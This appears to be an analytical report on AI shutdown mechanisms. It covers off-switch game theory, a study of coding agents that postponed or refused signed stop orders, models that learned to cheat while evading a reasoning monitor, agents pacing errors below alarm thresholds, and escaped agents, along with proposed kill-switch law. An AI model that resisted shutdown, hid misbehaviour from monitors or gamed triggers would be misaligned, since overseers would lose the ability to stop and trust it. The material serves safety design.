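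This reasoning applies to systems that choose actions by their expected results. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems work this way, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to choosing actions like this. Designers can use the theory to identify incentives they should avoid creating, but experiments are needed to find out whether current models act on those incentives.

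### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can take a particular action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The human knows whether the action is good but can't put that knowledge into a complete set of instructions.

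Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead defers to a human who never errs, the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

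People do make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a human who gives the wrong answer with a set probability. If that probability is e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If the probability e that the human answers wrongly is 0.1, deferring is worth 5. At 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting without asking, and above that the robot does better to act. At 0.5, the human's answer is no better than chance, and deferring is worth only 1.

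The threshold depends on how sure the robot is. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting stops deferring once the human is wrong more often than the robot expects to be:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
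| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any |

Ignoring a kill switch is sensible if the robot's confidence in its own judgment is justified. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But kill switches are meant partly to guard against misplaced confidence, and a robot with that fault has no reason to obey the switch.

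Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was more willing to defer but produced less value for its owner, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What the critics dispute

Neth disputes the assumption that the robot learns what the human really wants. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer is misleading, Rob should book without asking. Her answer might be misleading because people do deceive themselves about what they want.

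Rob would still want to hear Alice's answer provided Rob could then ignore it, so wanting her answer doesn't mean Rob would accept her order. The game's original appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would defer anyway. Neth points out that they now have to get the robot's starting beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard.

A programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system with a 10% chance of a sign error in its goal. In half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The system can gain at most 2, so people are better off never running it. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the system evaluates the order for itself, because the faulty system calculates that it should continue. If programmers hard-code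 obedience to the order instead, the expected gain is 0.9, as long as the system can't bypass the point where the order applies. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

A third assumption is that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code is in the old or new style, but only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs. New code crashes the computer if the system is old, whereas old code merely fails on the new system. An assistant that always asks the user first scores 1 on average. One that runs old code without asking, and asks only about new code, scores 1.75. So it is sometimes best for the assistant to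 act without asking, even when both players are perfectly rational and want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less.

The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking the human. At 99% confidence, deferring gains the robot only 0.1, so a short delay could outweigh the gain. The game further assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that could learn the same thing elsewhere might prefer to do so first and treat the off switch as an obstacle, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this point.

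*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a machine without any uncertainty will interfere with its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of deference. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether it is desirable or a flaw for a machine to overrule mistaken humans. For a kill switch it is a flaw, because the person pressing the switch may have no time to persuade anyone.

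### How interruptions distort learning

An AI system can learn to avoid being shut down even if it never reasons about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Ignoring travel time, these shutdowns reduce the average reward for outside work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers set the rewards correctly.

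Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. This can depend on one line of the agent's learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate an action's value from the reward it brings plus the value of what comes next. For the second part, Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action actually taken, even if an interruption forced it. In the warehouse, Sarsa would value going outside at 0.5 and Q-learning would value it at 1.

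Q-learning is safely interruptible as it stands, but Sarsa needs a change. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses a version of Sarsa that updates on the action it would have chosen itself, even when an interruption replaced that action.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A kill switch that always worked could prevent that, so the switch must sometimes fail early in training, with its chance of working rising towards 100%. The proof also covers only a finite number of situations, a setting very different from the open internet.

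A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from being stopped, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which learns that its plan was bad. People therefore have to correct the underlying fault in a safely interruptible agent by other means. Langlois and Everitt also note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions does not learn to avoid damaging itself.

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups with Sarsa as algorithms that need modification to be safely interruptible. A developer who gives every stopped run a score of zero may be training the agent to make stops less likely. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the stopped runs can also bias what the agent learns. At the least, developers should check whether a stop lowers an agent's training score.

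### Indifference, incomplete preferences and a wish to stop

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. When someone stops the agent, it receives a compensating reward equal to what it expected to get by carrying on. An agent that expects 10 gets 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the stop, even if it thinks the person is making a mistake. Carey objects that even a small benefit from avoiding the stop would give the agent a reason to avoid it. If the agent could put the shutdown equipment's computing power to another use worth 0.1, avoiding the stop would be worth 10.1. An agent with only this kind of indifference also has no reason to make its sub-agents stoppable.

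In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proposes leaving gaps in the agent's preferences. Among runs that end at noon, the invoice agent would prefer collecting ten debts to collecting five, and likewise among runs that end at 5 p.m. But it would have no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at 5 p.m. This differs from valuing the two runs equally, because collecting one more debt in the longer run wouldn't make the agent favour it. The agent could therefore work well without spending effort on changing when it stops. The main doubt is whether training can give a capable model such unusual preferences, and whether they would hold in situations the training didn't cover.

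*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with an off button between them. Designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any AI with dangerous abilities could get out and press the button. For example, if designers worry about unrestricted web access, visiting a particular website could trigger the shutdown. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it does its work instead. The mechanism doesn't need a human to notice the danger, and designers can add it to other safeguards. But they have to foresee every dangerous ability and, for each one, provide an exit that takes less skill than the dangerous act. They also have to resist the temptation to strengthen the inner sandbox after a shutdown and try again.

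### What current agents do when told to stop

Earlier experiments found that some models resist shutdown in certain test scenarios. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, measured how often agents obey a plain request to stop in the middle of ordinary programming work. The researchers cut off recorded agent runs, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the agent did next. They drew 50 runs from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they work through a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They planned 63,000 tests, using seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each run.

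Each request carried a digital signature. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the test software to check the signature. In separate runs on the first two sources, the team sent the same requests as plain text with no way to check them. This is how often the agents stopped:

| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
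|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 77.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 71.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 73.9% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 52.5% |

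Across all seven models, agents stopped in response to 96.8% of signed requests on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. The study's headline non-compliance rates are lower than these figures suggest, at 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. For signed requests, these rates count only agents that postponed, refused or kept working, and exclude empty or malformed replies. Such replies may be harmless mistakes, but an operator who needs an agent to stop can't rely on them.

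The wording of the shutdown request made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen postponed, refused or kept working in 27% of tests when the stated reason was a production emergency, but in only 2% when it was that the team had cancelled the task. A warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget also worked poorly, although it included an instruction to terminate immediately. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." A shutdown request should therefore leave out anything that an agent could read as a deadline.

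The team used another AI model to sort the agents' explanations for not stopping:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agreed to stop but chose "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
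| Other | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

An agent's stated reason may not be why it acted, and on SWE-bench more than half gave no reason. Still, the table suggests that much of the disobedience wasn't defiance. In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat cases, the agent accepted the order but picked the wrong command, which a simpler set of commands might fix.

### When a genuine order looks forged

On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason agents kept working after a stop request was that the request looked fake. Such suspicion is useful elsewhere, since developers want agents to ignore instructions hidden in files and web pages, but a genuine stop request that arrives in a program's output looks much like one of these. Most of these cases came from Qwen, and few of the suspicious agents used the signature check that would have shown whether the request was real.

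Agents can also make the opposite mistake and stop when they should carry on. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding unsigned stop requests in the files and query results that agents read as part of their work, 32 for each model. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15, GPT-5.6-Sol for 12, Fable for one and Qwen for none. The three models that most often obeyed genuine unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench were GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek, and two of those three were also among the easiest to fool. If an agent can't tell who sent a request, making it more obedient also makes it easier for a stranger to stop. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample was small and at least half of the hidden requests were in code files.

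With signatures, the average share of genuine requests that led the seven models to stop rose from about 93% to about 97% on SWE-bench, and from about 83% to about 90% on Terminal-Bench. However, DeepSeek stopped less often on Terminal-Bench when the requests were signed. This may be partly because the signed version gave it more instructions to follow, since it failed to register any choice in a fifth of those tests.

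Signing a stop order does little good if the model decides whether to check the signature and what to do with the result. On SWE-chat, 61% of the agents that postponed, refused or kept working did so after the test software had confirmed that the request was genuine. The harness should check the signature itself and, if it is valid, halt the agent's loop. Shutdown then doesn't depend on the model accepting the order or even seeing it. As in the study, the signature should cover the task's identifier and the time of the order as well as its text, so that nobody can reuse an old stop order on a different job.

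The model can then treat any stop request in a file or web page as ordinary data. If it isn't sure, it can pause and have the harness check the request. Pausing for a false request would waste a few seconds, but ignoring a genuine one could do far more harm.

### Whether the tests looked like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate each transcript from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test), but didn't measure whether the agents themselves recognised the tests. For the part of the transcript before the stop request, ratings averaged 0.43 for SWE-chat, 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench. When the request and the agent's response were included, the SWE-chat average rose to 0.79 and the others barely changed.

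The judges seem to have been quick to suspect a test, because they gave even transcripts of real use from another collection an average score of 0.81. By that standard, the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural as real work. Agents stopped about as often on them as on the far more recognisable SWE-bench tests. This is mildly reassuring but weak evidence, because the two sets used different tasks, software and scoring rules, and an agent may notice clues that an outside judge misses.

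### What a mechanism can assume

An operator can expect most current agents to stop when clearly asked. Asking is worthwhile when nothing suggests tampering, because a cooperative agent can also report which jobs and sub-agents are still running. But if an operator asked a fleet of 1,000 agents to stop and they behaved like those in the signed tests, between 30 and 100 would still be running. An out-of-band stop should therefore follow within seconds for any agent that hasn't stopped.

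An agent working against the operator may also interfere with that second stop, and good results on these tests are little evidence of how such an agent would behave. The team gave the agents their goals and tested only how they responded to a request, so an agent that behaved in a way that kept anyone from sending one would have had a perfect score. Gemini never postponed, refused or kept working in nearly 3,000 SWE-chat tests. If those tests were independent, the 3/n rule would put its rate of disobedience below about 0.1%. But they came from only 50 sessions, and if disobedience depends on the job, they show only that fewer than about 6% of jobs would provoke it.

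A company should therefore repeat such tests on its own tasks whenever it changes the model or the harness. It can also record which agents stopped when asked during real shutdowns and which it had to force to stop. If the share it has to force rises, that should trigger the shutdown controller, and the company should find out why before it gives those agents more access.

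## How triggers can be gamed or abused

Even an agent that would obey any stop order may never receive one if its behavior stays below the trigger threshold. Outsiders can deliberately trigger a stop to take a service offline, and the people in charge of a switch can disable it, leave it unused or use it against a rival. Designers can reduce each of these risks, but doing so usually makes stops slower or false triggers more common.

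### Staying just under the limit

If a controller pauses an agent at its fifth error in an hour, an agent that makes four errors every hour can make 96 errors a day without being paused. Training can settle on a pace that avoids interruption even if the agent doesn't plan it. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can also make four errors just before the reset and four just after without being paused. Counting errors over the most recent 60 minutes prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

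Cumulative budgets narrow the gap further. Take a sound agent that makes one error every two hours on average, at random. In a single hour luck matters a great deal, so the limit has to be ten times the average. Over a month the luck mostly evens out, and the limit can be much closer:

| Period | Limit | Sound agent's average | Most errors a day without reaching the limit | Chance that a sound agent reaches it in one period |
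|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 5 | 0.5 | 96 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Day | 25 | 12 | 24 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 30 days | 400 | 360 | 13, on average | 1 in 50 |

The controller needs all three limits because the monthly one alone would allow 399 errors in an afternoon. Reaching the monthly limit should prompt a review rather than a stop, because if the work becomes 15% harder, a sound agent will average 414 errors and reach the limit in most months.

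An error budget should cover the whole job. If each of ten sub-agents has its own allowance of four errors an hour, together they can make 960 errors a day without exceeding it. If a restart clears the count, an agent can also gain a new allowance by crashing. A shared budget that survives restarts prevents both problems, but one faulty sub-agent can then use it up and halt the other nine.

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for an agent to stay just below it. Suppose the controller picks each day's hourly limit at random from three to seven errors. An agent that makes four errors an hour then trips the limit on two days in five, and has less than a 3% chance of getting through a week without doing so. Its safe pace drops to two an hour, or 48 a day. The agent also has no known limit to rush towards, as traders seem to do when a market nears a halt. But an agent that is working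 properly would trip the random limit about once in two weeks, compared with once in eight months under a fixed limit of five. A secret limit is therefore better suited to a mild step such as closer monitoring than to a full stop, which can use a fixed limit. Auditors would need to see the secret settings, which must stay hidden from the agent.

It is harder for an agent to keep several independent signals below their trigger levels than just one. An agent that avoids errors by attempting less will look slow, and if it reports failures as successes, its reports won't match the count at the gate. If three independent signals each had a 50% chance of catching a fault, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. However, tripping on any one signal also increases false trips. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce them, but would also lower the share of faults caught to 50%.

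### Training against the trigger

A developer whose model keeps setting off an alarm may be tempted to penalise the model in training each time it does. Training then favours any change that lowers the penalty, whether it removes the fault or leaves it in a form that the alarm misses.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small language model on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the one visible test. They used hidden tests to measure how often it cheated. They trained three models, differing only in random seed, against each of two versions of a monitor that penalised a pattern of reasoning that tends to accompany cheating.

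At the end of training, the typical answer from each of the six models had a monitor score of zero. Three models cheated on 9 to 16% of problems and the other three on 88 to 94%. A model trained without a monitor cheated on 98%. The penalty may therefore have helped in half the runs, but nobody could have told which half from the monitor's scores. Zhou and Tao don't consider even the better three under control, because those models still cheated and might have got worse with more training.

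A third monitor failed because it was installed incorrectly. It had passed the same preliminary test as the others, but the training software read its score at a different point in the model's output from where the team had validated it. The score was close to zero from the first recorded step, and all three models trained with the monitor ended up cheating on at least 95% of problems. Running known bad examples through a monitor after installation is an easy way to catch such a mistake.

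The outcome also depends on how developers train the model. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of training against deception detectors, found that models sometimes stayed honest and sometimes learned to hide their deception. According to Zhou and Tao, models in that study stayed honest when they were penalized strongly enough both for setting off the detector and for moving far from the original model. Zhou and Tao used only a weak penalty for moving far from the original model in their own experiment, so their results may be worse than a careful developer would get.

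A shutdown trigger is safer if its alarm is not used in training at all. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument about a model's written reasoning. Training usually rewards the final answer and doesn't directly grade the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A developer who starts grading the reasoning may lose that evidence.

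Keeping monitoring signals separate from training signals takes care. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error let Anthropic's training system grade the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, much smaller error of this kind.

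Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the grading system receives. This would almost certainly have exposed the error that affected 8% of samples, but would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000. A better test for rare errors is to automatically alter the reasoning in many samples and see whether the grade changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but acknowledges that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal work. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on this evidence.

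The larger drawback is that the developer has to give up a useful training signal and find the fault by other means. Choosing between models has a similar effect to training. A company that tests twenty versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms may have picked the one whose faults are hardest to detect. It should therefore use one set of checks to train and select models, and reserve another, based on different evidence, for the shutdown controller.

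### Agents that want to be stopped

An agent can also try to trigger a shutdown if its goal is to be shut down, as in Conitzer's nested sandboxes. *Shutdown-Seeking AI* also defends this kind of goal, but discusses the objection that such an agent would have a reason to manipulate people into stopping it. If the agent can reach its own off button, it will press it, so the risk comes mainly from agents that want to stop and can't. Giving every agent a harmless way to end its own run removes the reason to provoke people. Some agents may then quit when the work is difficult, and the company will need to track how often that happens.

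### Using the switch to knock out a service

When a shutdown mechanism fails closed, attackers can stop the service by breaking the mechanism, a type of denial-of-service attack. For example, jamming the signing server halts every agent whose lease depends on it.

A backup signing server helps, and so does letting permissions expire in stages. An agent that misses its heartbeats could lose payments and outgoing email after 30 seconds but keep read access for ten minutes. A brief attack would then disrupt much less. But a misbehaving agent could also keep reading for those ten minutes, so agents with access to passwords or other secrets should lose all permissions at once.

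Outsiders can also set off the alarms. If a company shuts down its customer-service agent after 20 alarms in an hour, one hostile customer can shut it down by setting off all 20. The company can limit the damage by having each alarm stop only the session that caused it, and by requiring alarms from, say, ten unrelated accounts before stopping the whole service. But a real fault would then have to set off alarms in ten accounts before the controller stopped the service, and an attacker with enough accounts could still force a stop. The controller should also distinguish between what an agent receives and what it does. A hostile message is evidence against its sender, so the controller can discard the message and let the agent continue unless the agent starts to act on the message.

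Requiring stop orders to be digitally signed keeps strangers from issuing them directly, but signing can fail in an emergency. The person on duty may have left the key at the office, or the certificate may have expired. Companies can issue spare keys and practise using them, though spare keys add some risk of theft.

A forged shutdown order does less harm if it can stop only a small part of a service. A company could let the staff on duty stop single sessions with their own keys and require a more closely guarded key to shut down the whole service. That works when responders know which session is causing the problem. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a person who is misusing a commercial model, whereas an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures and more coordination. The guarded key would therefore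 cause the most delay in the most serious cases.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) uses this worry to argue against the AI Kill Switch Act. The argument is strongest against a single switch that controls many companies' systems. Nvidia's objection to controls built into chips is also about this kind of switch. If each company has its own keys, a thief who steals one set can stop only one company, but a government that needed to stop several companies at once would have to reach them all.

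### How many people should approve a stop

Requiring several people to approve a stop protects against a stolen key or a malicious employee. Suppose a company has three approvers. Each has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, and each has a 1% chance a year of issuing a wrongful order, whether through malice or because someone has stolen their key. If these chances are independent:

| Who must approve | Chance of a genuine stop within five minutes | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
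|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51% | 0.0001% |

Requiring approval from two of three people cuts the risk of abuse a hundredfold but makes a late stop about thirteen times as likely. This calculation overstates the benefit of stricter rules, because one convincing false report could fool all three people. Each person should check different evidence before approving.

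A provisional stop avoids most of the delay. Any one approver can pause the agent immediately, and a second has 30 minutes to confirm. If nobody does, the agent returns in a restricted state. An unconfirmed wrongful order therefore stops the agent for only half an hour, and requiring a second signature to repeat the order prevents one person from pausing the agent again and again. However, if the second approver is asleep, a dangerous agent could regain some of its access. When there are signs of escape or tampering, the pause should last until someone has reviewed it, even though a malicious insider could then cause a longer outage.

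### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Staff who face constant false alarms find ways to silence them. Hospitals are the best-known example. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated that 85 to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical response. KFF Health News' *Sounding An Alarm On Alarms* describes how workers turn alarms off, lower the volume or change the settings to levels unsafe for the patient.

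*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites a federal database with more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. The Joint Commission's own records for a similar period listed 80 deaths and 13 serious injuries. The commission cautions that reporting to it is mostly voluntary and covers only a small share of events, so its figures can't be used to measure how common such deaths are or whether they are increasing. Still, the figures show that alarm problems can be fatal even where staff are trained and a life is clearly at stake.

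After an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers didn't want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. The rig's owner, Transocean, replied that the crew could still sound it by hand and that the setting prevented needless alarms over minor faults. By both accounts, when a sensor detected danger, the general alarm would not sound unless a person triggered it.

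An AI company should expect similar pressure. In the earlier example, fewer than one in a hundred of the first monitor's alarms were real, no better than the worst hospital figure. If that monitor flags 90% of bad sessions but staff act on only half of its alarms, the company acts on 45% of bad sessions.

The first remedy for needless alarms is better settings. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) attributes many needless hospital alarms to limits that are too tight and default settings that nobody has adjusted for the patient. Limits for an agent should also fit its job, because an agent that tests software will produce far more errors than one that sends reminders. Tuning takes time, and somebody could get each special setting wrong.

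The company can also make it harder to mute an alarm permanently. It could let the person on duty silence one for an hour but require someone outside the team to approve any permanent change. The outside approver will know less about the system and may delay a sensible correction. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, ignoring an alarm doesn't silence it, but tired responders could still start routinely calling every alarm false. To detect this, a company can plant a few realistic test alarms and count how many its staff dismiss, though each test adds to the workload that caused the problem.

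### When stopping is bad for business

An alarm may not lead to a stop even if everyone believes it. As Vermeer told Hall, "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even one that is trivial to build.

Suppose a stop would cost a company $5 million in lost business and prevent an incident that would do $100 million of harm, of which the company would have to pay $10 million. If all the harm is counted, the stop is worthwhile when the incident is at least 5% likely, but a company that counts only its own losses has a financial incentive to wait until the chance reaches 50%.

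Making the company liable for all the harm would bring its threshold down to 5%. But liability works poorly for the worst incidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. A partial stop that worked as well as a full one but cost a tenth as much would also lower the company's threshold to 5%, without any change in liability.

The employee who orders the stop has a similar problem, because the disruption from a needless shutdown is easier to see than the disaster that a good one prevented. A company can promise not to punish stops made in good faith, and investigate late stops as thoroughly as needless ones, though this will probably lead to more needless stops.

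Companies sometimes resist the pressure Vermeer describes. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after the automatic stop failed, even though this hurt its research. But by then it had suffered the Hugging Face break-in, and lawmakers were asking about its shutdown plans. A company that had not had an embarrassing incident would have less reason to pause.

### The switch as a weapon

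Anyone who can order a stop can also use that power to punish a critic or damage a competitor. It can be hard to tell such misuse from genuine caution, as with the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass the safeguards on one of the models, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier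 blacklisting.

These facts justify suspicion but don't prove retaliation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. The partner that gave the warning was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible, but it also sells its own AI models.

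Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains of a "total lack of rules" for turning off such a model. It also argues that the models may make people safer, in which case a mistaken shutdown does harm beyond lost revenue. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported giving the government power to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

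Requiring an independent tester to reproduce the problem would have addressed the main factual dispute in June. If the tester also ran the same test on comparable models, it would be harder to single out one company. Both steps take time, perhaps days, which is acceptable for a weakness that other models share but not for an attack in progress.

Courts are another check on abuse. Lawfare reports that the start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order on June 22. The controls ended before the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so even a fast court would have had little time to shorten the shutdown. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Department of War, a federal judge ruled for the company in late August. Calvert (2026, *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*) treats that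 ruling as a warning against flimsy allegations of security threats. Noble and McSherry (2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*) had earlier called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

Requiring court approval before a stop would prevent more abuse but delay urgent stops. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies refused to act, the realistic way to cut power to a rogue AI system would be through the courts, and that officials could not do it quickly within the law. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the same dilemma, warning that a shutdown power will be misused against political or commercial targets if too few people control it, but will be useless when most needed if control is spread too widely.

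A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, and a second order would need new evidence. In June that would have ended the shutdown after 7 days instead of 18, unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend it. But a dangerous system could come back online because the evidence was too secret or too technical to convince a judge within a week.

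A developer can also abuse its own kill switch, for example by claiming a safety emergency to cut off a customer over a pricing dispute. To discourage this, the customer's contract could require the developer to record the trigger and the evidence for each shutdown. Full records might teach some customers how to evade the monitors, so an independent reviewer could review the full record and give the customer a summary.

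## Who may order a shutdown, and what laws require

A contract can limit when a developer cuts off one customer, but only legislation can settle who may stop a dangerous model altogether. Little US law addresses this. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, notes that many AI companies have agreed to show their models to government agencies, but no rule requires them to maintain a way to intervene in a model's activities or turn it off. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

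### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to large commercial operators. A company would be covered if it meets three conditions. It must run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product built on such a system. It must offer that system or product to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

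If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the newest models would be the most likely to fall outside the law. A model released in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover it until the following January, and its developer may have replaced it by then. DHS could close this gap by counting a company's revenue from all its large models together.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast interprets it as covering only systems offered to third parties.

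The bill could be read more broadly. OpenAI sells other large models, so it would be a covered company anyway, and the bill defines covered technology by the cost of computing alone. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that it includes everything an agent does during a test run. Adding a sentence that ends the exemption when a system reaches anything outside the test would resolve the ambiguity.

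### What a company would have to be able to do

DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. In CSET's terms, the first three work at the level of the inference service, so they would not stop leftover programs or cancel stolen passwords. The bill does not define "shut down," so DHS would have to decide whether it includes training runs, such as the one from which an OpenAI model escaped in September.

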